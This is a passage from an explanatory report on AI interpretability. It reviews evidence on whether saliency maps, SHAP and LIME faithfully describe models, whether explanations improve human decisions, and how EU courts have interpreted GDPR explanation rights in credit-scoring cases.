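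The gap in accuracy depends so much on the task that an organisation has to measure it on its own data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommended starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying an additive model, and measuring how much accuracy each further step in complexity adds. That advice still works, although the last step should now include a pretrained network.

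### Images, sound and text

The trade-off between readability and accuracy holds much more consistently for photographs, recordings and free text. No model that a person can follow from the pixels to the answer is nearly as accurate as a deep network at recognising what is in a photograph.

Researchers therefore usually compare an unrestricted network with one that has a readable stage near the end, and the loss of accuracy can be small. When Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottlenecks in 2020, their best version misidentified about 20% of bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the concept version was slightly more accurate. The signs that radiologists usually look for were evidently enough to grade arthritis, whereas the list of bird features left out something that helped to tell species apart.

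When Madsen and colleagues added a layer of named concepts to a language model, performance also dropped only slightly. In all these designs, however, only one stage is readable and most of the network stays opaque, so the results don't show how much performance a model would lose by meeting the full definition of interpretable.

A hospital can get a fully readable model for scans by having radiologists record what they see in a table, with one row per scan. A points score or an additive model then makes predictions from those findings. The hospital has to pay for the radiologists' time, and the model can use only what they notice. Such a model could not have learned to tell a man's retina from a woman's, because no ophthalmologist knew which features to record.

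## Whether post-hoc explanations show what the model did

Researchers test explanations of large networks indirectly because they have no table like the benefits office's four rows to check them against. They scramble a model's weights to see whether the explanation changes, or delete the inputs the explanation ranks highest to see whether the model's output changes. They also build tasks where they know the right explanation in advance.

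### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the maps people use to explain image networks look much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using a neural network. A convincing map might therefore show only what is in the photograph. To test this, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. A network with random weights can no longer recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognised one should change.

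| Map | How it works | After scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a slight change in each pixel | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Heat map from a late layer | Changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, dropping negative values on the way back | Hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The two previous maps multiplied together | Hardly changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Looked similar, but signs were scrambled |
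| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up between a baseline image and the photograph | Looked similar, but signs were scrambled |

Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to show a tiger cat's stripes. In the last two rows, the sign records whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. Someone looking only at brightness could still see the bird and would miss the change. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) traced this to multiplication by the input image, which carries the image's own patterns into the map whatever the weights are. They also found that conclusions from image tests do not transfer directly to text.

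In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. If a saliency map looks the same after the diagnoses for a set of scans are shuffled, it does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

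Later researchers questioned whether failing this check proves that a method's maps are wrong. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so trained and untrained networks may both respond to it, and a correct map would then highlight it for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built pictures with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the check.

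Passing a randomization check, which tests whether a map changes when the network's layers are scrambled, doesn't prove much either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that random noise gets an excellent score, because one noisy map never resembles the next. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass. A faithful map should also keep some of its features when the later layers are scrambled. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the network won't respond to it after scrambling either. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than the gradient or Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than both on the randomization check.

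Developers can also adjust a method until it passes the check. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input to compare the gradients for every possible label instead of using only the chosen one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a new image model and took the large change in the maps as a sign that they show what the model responds to. That conclusion is too strong, given Binder and colleagues' result about noise. Although the check can expose a map that doesn't depend on the model, it can't show that a map is right.

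### Deleting inputs and damaging explanations

Deletion tests check an explanation more directly, by removing or changing an input and measuring how much the model's score changes. For the flagged benefits claimant, removing the late income report or the second employer lowers the score, while changing the claimant's age has no effect, so an explanation that ranked age first would fail the test.

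Blacking out part of a photograph may lower the network's output simply because the altered image is unlike anything in its training data. Blurring the region instead reduces this problem. Madsen and colleagues avoid it in their language model, Steerling-8B, by hiding words throughout training, so that inputs with missing words resemble its training data.

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses a stricter version called remove-and-retrain. It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and trains a new classifier on what is left. If the new classifier is much less accurate, the deleted pixels held useful information. But the explanation was meant for the original classifier, and the new one may rely on clues that the original did not use.

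The scores from all these tests can also mislead. Selbæk and Hammer checked six measures of explanation quality by damaging explanations and recording how often each measure rated the original as better. They either added noise or shuffled the explanation, which kept the sizes of the effects but assigned them to the wrong input values. Choosing at random would be right half the time.

| Measure | What it rewards | Preferred the original to the shuffled version | Average over all damage |
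|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Credits that match the effect of removing inputs | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's test | Explanations that can reproduce the model's predictions | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanations that change little when inputs change slightly | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | Credits that match the effect of small random changes | 34.7% | 73.8% |
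| Sparseness | Credit concentrated on a few inputs | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | Credit concentrated on a few inputs | 28.3% | 32.4% |

The last two measures were not designed to measure faithfulness, but software packages often report them next to measures that were. Someone who chose the explanation with the best sparseness score would usually have picked the damaged one. Selbæk and Hammer also cite a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, in which several measures gave wrong scores even for transparent models with known explanations.

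### How often methods disagree

Many practitioners compare several explanations instead of testing one. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

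Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods. One network they tested used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether COMPAS would rate them high or low risk. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those facts in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on credit data with 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position.

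On photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended on whether they ranked regions of the image or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked regions with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, ranked pixels with almost no correlation (0.001).

Two explanations can conflict without either being wrong, because they may use different baselines. Practitioners therefore need to know what each method measures, but Krishna and colleagues found that many chose between methods for other reasons.

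In one study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of conflicting explanations. When they saw a disagreement and SHAP was one of the options, they chose SHAP about two-thirds of the time. They cited a method's theory or how recent it was in a third of their answers, and said that one explanation fitted their intuition better in another third. Choosing by intuition is risky, because a doctor might have dismissed a correct report that the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective because it seemed implausible.

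Fourteen of the participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's widely quoted figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Another response is to train the model so that the explanation methods agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This spares staff from choosing between them, but it changes the model, and two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

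### Similar cases and retrained models

Post-hoc explanations can also differ between almost identical cases. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that these differences are unavoidable when a simple model approximates a complicated one, and that they make such explanations unsuitable for institutions that must treat like cases alike.

Some of the instability comes from the model itself. Suppose the benefits network accepted fractions, and two claimants had each reported half of their income late. One had a second employer for 49% of the year and the other for 51%. Their scores would be 24.9 and 25.4. But the unit that detects the combination is inactive for the first claimant and active for the second, so the gradients are 20 and 10 for the first and 50 and 40 for the second. Both pairs of gradients are correct, because the network responds differently on either side of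 50%. LIME is also unstable because each run draws different random copies of the case.

Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained models repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and ranked the inputs by their average SHAP values. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

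They also proved that no method can fix this while ranking every input. Suppose income and debt are closely correlated, and two equally accurate credit models rely on them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. A method can avoid both problems only by reporting a tie, which leaves the two inputs unranked.

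Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report that this cuts reversals to below 1%. The average is a better guide to what the data support, but it doesn't describe the model that refused a particular applicant. That model's own SHAP values may have been correct.

### What an input's credit leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large group of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a positive credit doesn't necessarily mean that increasing the input would raise the score, and a credit of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the input is irrelevant. People often interpret credits in these ways.

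The methods in this group are complete, meaning the credits they give to the inputs add up to the gap between the model's output and its baseline average. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. The methods are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone.

Two hypothetical lending models use income as their only input. The baseline is a group of past applicants, half of whom earned £20,000 and half £60,000.

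| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 40 | 60 |
| £30,000 | 50 | 50 |
| £31,000 | 51 | 49 |
| £60,000 | 40 | 20 |

Both models' scores average 40 across the baseline, so an applicant who earns £30,000 gets a credit of +10 for income from either model. Earning £1,000 more would raise the score in model A and lower it in model B. The applicant can't tell from the credit which model the bank uses.

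The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that inputs can vary continuously, that some baseline cases lie outside the neighbourhood being asked about, and that the model could have been any of a wide range of functions, including ones made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition. Under these assumptions, for any credit and any behaviour near the case, some possible model has both. If a rule uses credits to decide whether raising an input would help, and is guaranteed to be right 70% of the time when it would, it can't be guaranteed to be right more than 30% of the time when it wouldn't, which is no better than guessing with a weighted coin.

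One team used Shapley values to study which entry rules cancer trials could drop, and took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that the values alone could not establish this, though it doesn't show that the team was wrong.

A guarantee has to cover the worst case, but explanations might work better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the input at all, then checked the predictions by varying the input over a small range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images, where each input was a single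 pixel.

SHAP was built to explain why a score differs from the average, while these tests examined small changes. The tests are still relevant because many people use SHAP to advise applicants who want to improve their score, and those applicants need to know what effect changes would have.

Running the model again can test directly whether it responds to a particular feature of the input. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test for a response to a watermark covering ten pixels. The test would never report a response that didn't exist, and would detect a real one more than 90% of the time. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change, and the number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of pixels.

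### Credit for an input the model ignores

Another objection is that Shapley values can give credit to an input the model never uses. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two 2020 papers, by Merrick and Taly and by Janzing and colleagues, that show this for a version called conditional SHAP. When an input is missing, this version averages the model's output over people who resemble the claimant in the remaining inputs.

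Suppose half the claimants in a district are under 30, have two employers, reported income late and score 70. The other half are older, have neither of the other two features and score 10, so the average is 40. Any one of the three facts about a young claimant is enough to predict the other two, and therefore the score. Conditional SHAP then divides the 30 points above the average equally among the three facts, so age gets 10 points even though its weight in the network is zero.

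The usual reply is to fill in missing inputs without regard to the known ones. The late report then gets 17.5 points, the second employer 12.5 and age none. But this calculation includes combinations that don't occur in the district, such as a late report with only one employer. A real network may give strange outputs for these combinations because its training data contained none.

The conditional version is also defensible as an answer to a different question. Age helps predict who gets flagged in this district, even though the network ignores it. An auditor who confused the two versions could wrongly accuse the office of using age, or clear a network that disadvantages young people through other inputs.

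In practice, the choice may often matter less than this example suggests. Selbæk and Hammer compared two versions of SHAP for tree models, one of each type, and found almost no difference in how well they reproduced the models' predictions. This result is an average over many cases, so the difference could still be large for an individual.

### Faulty methods and the limits of any summary

Some of these failures are specific to particular methods, and better methods or software can fix them. In Selbæk and Hammer's test, LIME's effects reproduced 54% of the variation in the models' predictions and SHAP's reproduced 80%. But LIME's usual settings shrink all its effects, and rescaling the effects raised its figure to 76%. The standard LIME software also stores two copies of some results with opposite signs, so a programmer who picks the wrong copy turns every reason for a prediction into a reason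 against it.

Other limits apply to even the best method. If benefits claimants are spread evenly over the four combinations, an explanation that gives each input one separate effect can account for at most 89% of the variation in their scores, because it cannot represent the extra 30 points for having both features. Adding an effect for the pair would solve this here, but a model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs, too many for a reader to take in.

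Any short summary also fits many different models, which is a problem only if those models differ in a way that matters to the reader. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, but not to gradients, LIME or counterfactuals. The result about correlated inputs applies to any method that ranks them all.

Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that people can deliberately make explanations misrepresent a model, so an organisation's own explanations need independent checks.

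### Where the evidence supports post-hoc explanation

Post-hoc explanations are most reliable when they answer a precise question that can be checked by rerunning the model. For example, anyone with access to the benefits network can confirm a counterfactual by changing the input and seeing whether the score changes as predicted. A gradient is similarly reliable for estimating the effect of a very small change to one input.

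Less reliable explanations can still give developers leads to test, as they did with the newsgroup classifier. SHAP curves can show an auditor reasonably well how a model for tabular data treats each input on average, provided the auditor measures how much of the model's behaviour the curves reproduce.

When a letter lists an applicant's four largest SHAP values as the reasons for refusing a loan, there is much weaker evidence that the list shows what the model did. Another explanation method or a retrained model might produce a different list, and the applicant could not tell from any of these lists whether earning more would help.

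## Whether explanations improve human decisions

A doctor or caseworker could have a perfectly faithful explanation and still make the same mistakes. To test whether explanations help, researchers have to compare people who get advice and an explanation with people who get only the same advice. Comparing the first group with people who get no help isn't enough, because the advice itself may account for the whole improvement.

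### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

A person who receives a recommendation can follow it or reject it, and the recommendation can be right or wrong:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Right decision | Mistake (underreliance) |
| Advice is wrong | Mistake (overreliance) | Chance to decide correctly |

Overreliance means following a system's advice when the advice is wrong. Researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer only when there are two options, because with more the person still has to find the right one.

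Greater trust in the software helps only when its advice is right. Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office reviews 100 claims, and the advice is right for 80 of them. Without explanations, the caseworker follows 70 of the 80 right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting the other 12 wrong ones brings the number of correct decisions to 82. With explanations, the caseworker follows 76 of the right recommendations and 14 of the wrong ones, rejecting only 6, so the total is still 82. Accuracy is unchanged, although agreement with the software has risen from 78% to 90% and a survey would probably show more trust.

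Even specialists can rely far too heavily on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten right and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Explanations could have improved these decisions if they had helped the radiologists notice the wrong suggestions.

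### Explanations written by language models

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fluent written explanations improve people's decisions. Half of the 320 participants, recruited online, predicted whether people earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether students would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also read explanations that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

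The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than people who saw predictions alone. Much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions, but the researchers had not planned to analyze right and wrong predictions separately, so this result is weaker evidence than the other two. GPT-4o, which wrote the explanations, is also an old model. Newer models wrote similar explanations from the same prompts, but the researchers did not test those on people.

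Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that whether explanations help depends on the task. They first gave 27 people puzzles that involved finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. People solved 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation. In a second study, with 100 people, neither written explanations nor heat maps significantly improved on the AI's answer alone.

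The same team then gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the American law-school admission test, the LSAT. The AI was right on six of the ten:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
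| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this study, the language model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, probably because readers can check a written argument against the question, whereas a description of a visual pattern is hard to match to the picture. But each group had only 20 people, and the same test statistic appears for accuracy and for correcting errors, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

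Language models' explanations may also help some doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists diagnosed more cases correctly when a model's output included step-by-step reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis. A list of alternative diagnoses did not help as much. A model's stated reasoning can leave out what determined its answer, so these doctors may have benefited from a sound medical argument whether or not it described how the model reached its diagnosis.

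### When people and software are about equally accurate

Many earlier studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that in these studies the software alone was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study on detecting deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the software 87.0%, and people with the software's help 74.6%. An explanation could raise accuracy in such a task merely by persuading people to agree with the software more often.

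Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where people and software were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions, and earned more for accuracy. The software was right for 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. One group saw the software's recommendation and confidence level, while other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words chosen by LIME or phrases chosen by a person. For LSAT questions, it was a short argument written by a person. About 100 people in each group completed the task.

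On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, people who saw the software's recommendation and its confidence 89%, and people who also saw highlighted words 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the software was right and lower it when the software was wrong. On book reviews, however, accuracy on the software's mistakes was about 5% higher with explanations. Most people could spot those mistakes on their own, and may have learned to be more sceptical.

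The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the software was unsure. People then agreed less with its uncertain recommendations, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. They could benefit from doubting a recommendation only if they then worked out the right answer.

The wider literature shows a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a unit that allows comparison between tasks, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to how well the combination did.

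The results did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

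Their result on explanations averages over very different tasks and kinds of explanation, so some explanations could still improve decisions while others worsen them. It also predates most research on explanations generated by language models. A smaller meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers, summarised in *Explain To Decide* (2023), likewise found no significant difference between advice with explanations and advice alone.

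### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test in medicine of whether explanations protect people from bad advice. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

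Participants diagnosed two of the cases without AI, to establish a baseline. Six others came with predictions, some from a standard model and some from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Chance decided whether a participant saw only the predictions (231 people) or also image explanations highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used (226 people). Baseline accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

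| Change from baseline, in percentage points | Predictions alone | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good, and explanations did not significantly reduce that harm. The data are compatible with explanations having had an effect anywhere from nearly three points worse to about seven points better, so a modest benefit cannot be ruled out.

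The explanations did show signs of the model's bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician diagnosing one patient had to notice the odd highlight, understand what it meant, and then reach a diagnosis without the model.

Heat maps have also added little in more ordinary conditions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

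Some studies with better results did not test whether people could reject bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their accuracy.

### Seeing the whole model

Rudin would expect better results from a readable model, since people can see its actual calculation instead of an approximation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same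 predictions, so only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, people who could see how the two-feature model worked were best at anticipating its predictions. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people given the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. On average, people in every group would have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

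The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000, which was clearly too much. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the weights showed where it came from. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave the same result.

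Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed numbers distracted people from noticing how unusual the apartment was. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. They corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a difference. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and the visible weights did no harm there either. A hospital could show similar warnings or have staff make their own estimates first, whether or not its model is readable.

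These results are evidence against the idea that a readable model automatically helps the person using it. They are weaker evidence against using readable models to find faults, because the researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the model's weights and working out where it would fail.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. If reading an explanation is as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the problem is hard and the explanation makes the answer easy to check.

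In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A scripted AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. It explained each suggestion by highlighting a route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Checking the route was much quicker than solving a large maze.

Highlighting the route did not reduce overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but on mazes of 50 by 50 it did, and people also became more accurate. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but did not help, because following them took too much work. When the highlight turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody in a group of 15 accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

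Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, by their judgement, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, people and AI together did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without explanations.

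This pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory well, but they decided which explanations could be checked after the results were known. They also classified written arguments for LSAT questions as impossible to check, which looks doubtful after Cohen and colleagues' experiment. Their theory does allow for degrees of verification, so a clear argument might help even if a vague one doesn't.

On this account, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A highlighted route shows that an exit is reachable, even if the program found the exit some other way. But even perfectly faithful SHAP values may not show whether a prediction is right. A judge who learns that a defendant's age added two points to a risk score still can't tell whether that defendant will reoffend. Faithfulness matters much more to an auditor, who wants to know how the model will treat other people.

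The account could also explain why heat maps sometimes work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looking for defects in electronic products and radiologists looking for lesions on chest X-rays both did better with heat maps than with the AI's verdict alone. A worker can check a highlighted scratch by looking at it. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had a harder job, because they could not tell which of three diseases was making a patient breathless just by looking at the highlighted part of an X-ray.

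In the benefits office, the caseworker can only partly check an explanation that cites the late income report and the second employer. The caseworker can look up both facts, but confirming them does not show whether the claim is wrong.

### From experiments to clinics, courts and welfare offices

Most of these participants were online workers with little at stake, and it is unclear which way this skews the results. The maze study suggests that people check more carefully when the stakes are higher, but doctors and caseworkers often have less time and may stop checking software that is usually right. The AI was wrong in 16% of the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study and 40% of Cohen and colleagues' questions, so participants had more practice at spotting mistakes than staff who see one a month would. Participants in several experiments also learned immediately whether each answer was right,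 which rarely happens at work.

Jabbour and colleagues' results are more relevant to hospitals because their participants were clinicians. But the clinicians read case descriptions in a survey, whereas in a hospital they could have examined the patient, ordered another test or asked a colleague. The researchers also deliberately made the bias severe. The study is good evidence that clinicians can miss a clear warning in an explanation, but weaker evidence of how often patients would be harmed. The Swedish mammography trial involved real patients, but did not compare advice with and without explanations.

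The evidence is thinnest for courts, lenders and welfare offices. Fok and Weld's table includes one experiment on pretrial detention, three on predicting reoffending and one on lending. None of the five showed people and AI together doing better than either alone. In most of these experiments, online workers made forecasts, and forecasting is only part of what a judge does.

A welfare office could test whether explanations help its caseworkers catch wrong recommendations. It could select closed claims with known outcomes, include some with wrong recommendations, and randomly assign caseworkers to see the recommendations with or without explanations. If the caseworkers who saw explanations accepted as many wrong recommendations as the others, the office would know not to count the explanations as a safeguard.

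## What the law requires to be explained

Most laws on explaining decisions protect the person affected, so a welfare office might owe a claimant an explanation even if explanations do not make its caseworkers more accurate. These laws differ on whether an organisation must explain how the software works, why it made a decision, or what evidence supports a recommendation.

### When a score counts as a decision

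Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

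Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding introduction, so lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation.

The word "solely" also seemed to exclude decision support, where a person makes the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) narrowed that exclusion. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her her score and described its methods in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its clients made the decisions.

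The judges ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Without this ruling, the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would have had no duty to explain a decision it had not made, and the bank generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores.

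The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it counts as "drawing strongly" on it. A welfare office whose caseworkers almost always follow the software would find it hard to argue that its staff make the decisions. It could still argue that an investigation affects a claimant less than a loan refusal affects an applicant.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could use an automated decision for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The amendments to the EU's AI Act that became law in July 2026 were separate from this proposal and did not change Article 22.

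### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court documents as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough. The agency sent CK nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligations.

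CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency would also have to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

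The Austrian judges referred the case to the CJEU, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complex.

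Like NIST's principles, the ruling requires an explanation to be accurate and understandable. CK's case shows why accuracy matters, since the favourable information she received did not match the assessment that led to the refusal. The judges said the agency would have to explain any such difference.

The judges also suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment does not use the term or guarantee that one will always be enough. The person must also be able to understand which of their data the company used. If the benefits office told a claimant only that their score would have been 30 with one employer, that would be true but would not reveal that the late income report also counted. A better letter would list the facts the network used and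 give counterfactuals for both the number of employers and the late report.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could no longer apply its general rule denying access when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. Northpointe, by contrast, kept the COMPAS formula secret even from the judges who sentenced Eric Loomis and heard his appeal.

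Under this procedure, people still depend on an authority or court to check a disputed explanation. Metikoš (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest automated decisions. The ruling requires understandable explanations but excludes in-depth technical information, and its procedure for trade secrets is burdensome. CK may therefore learn why the agency rated her badly but be unable to check whether its explanation is true.

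### Article 86 of the AI Act

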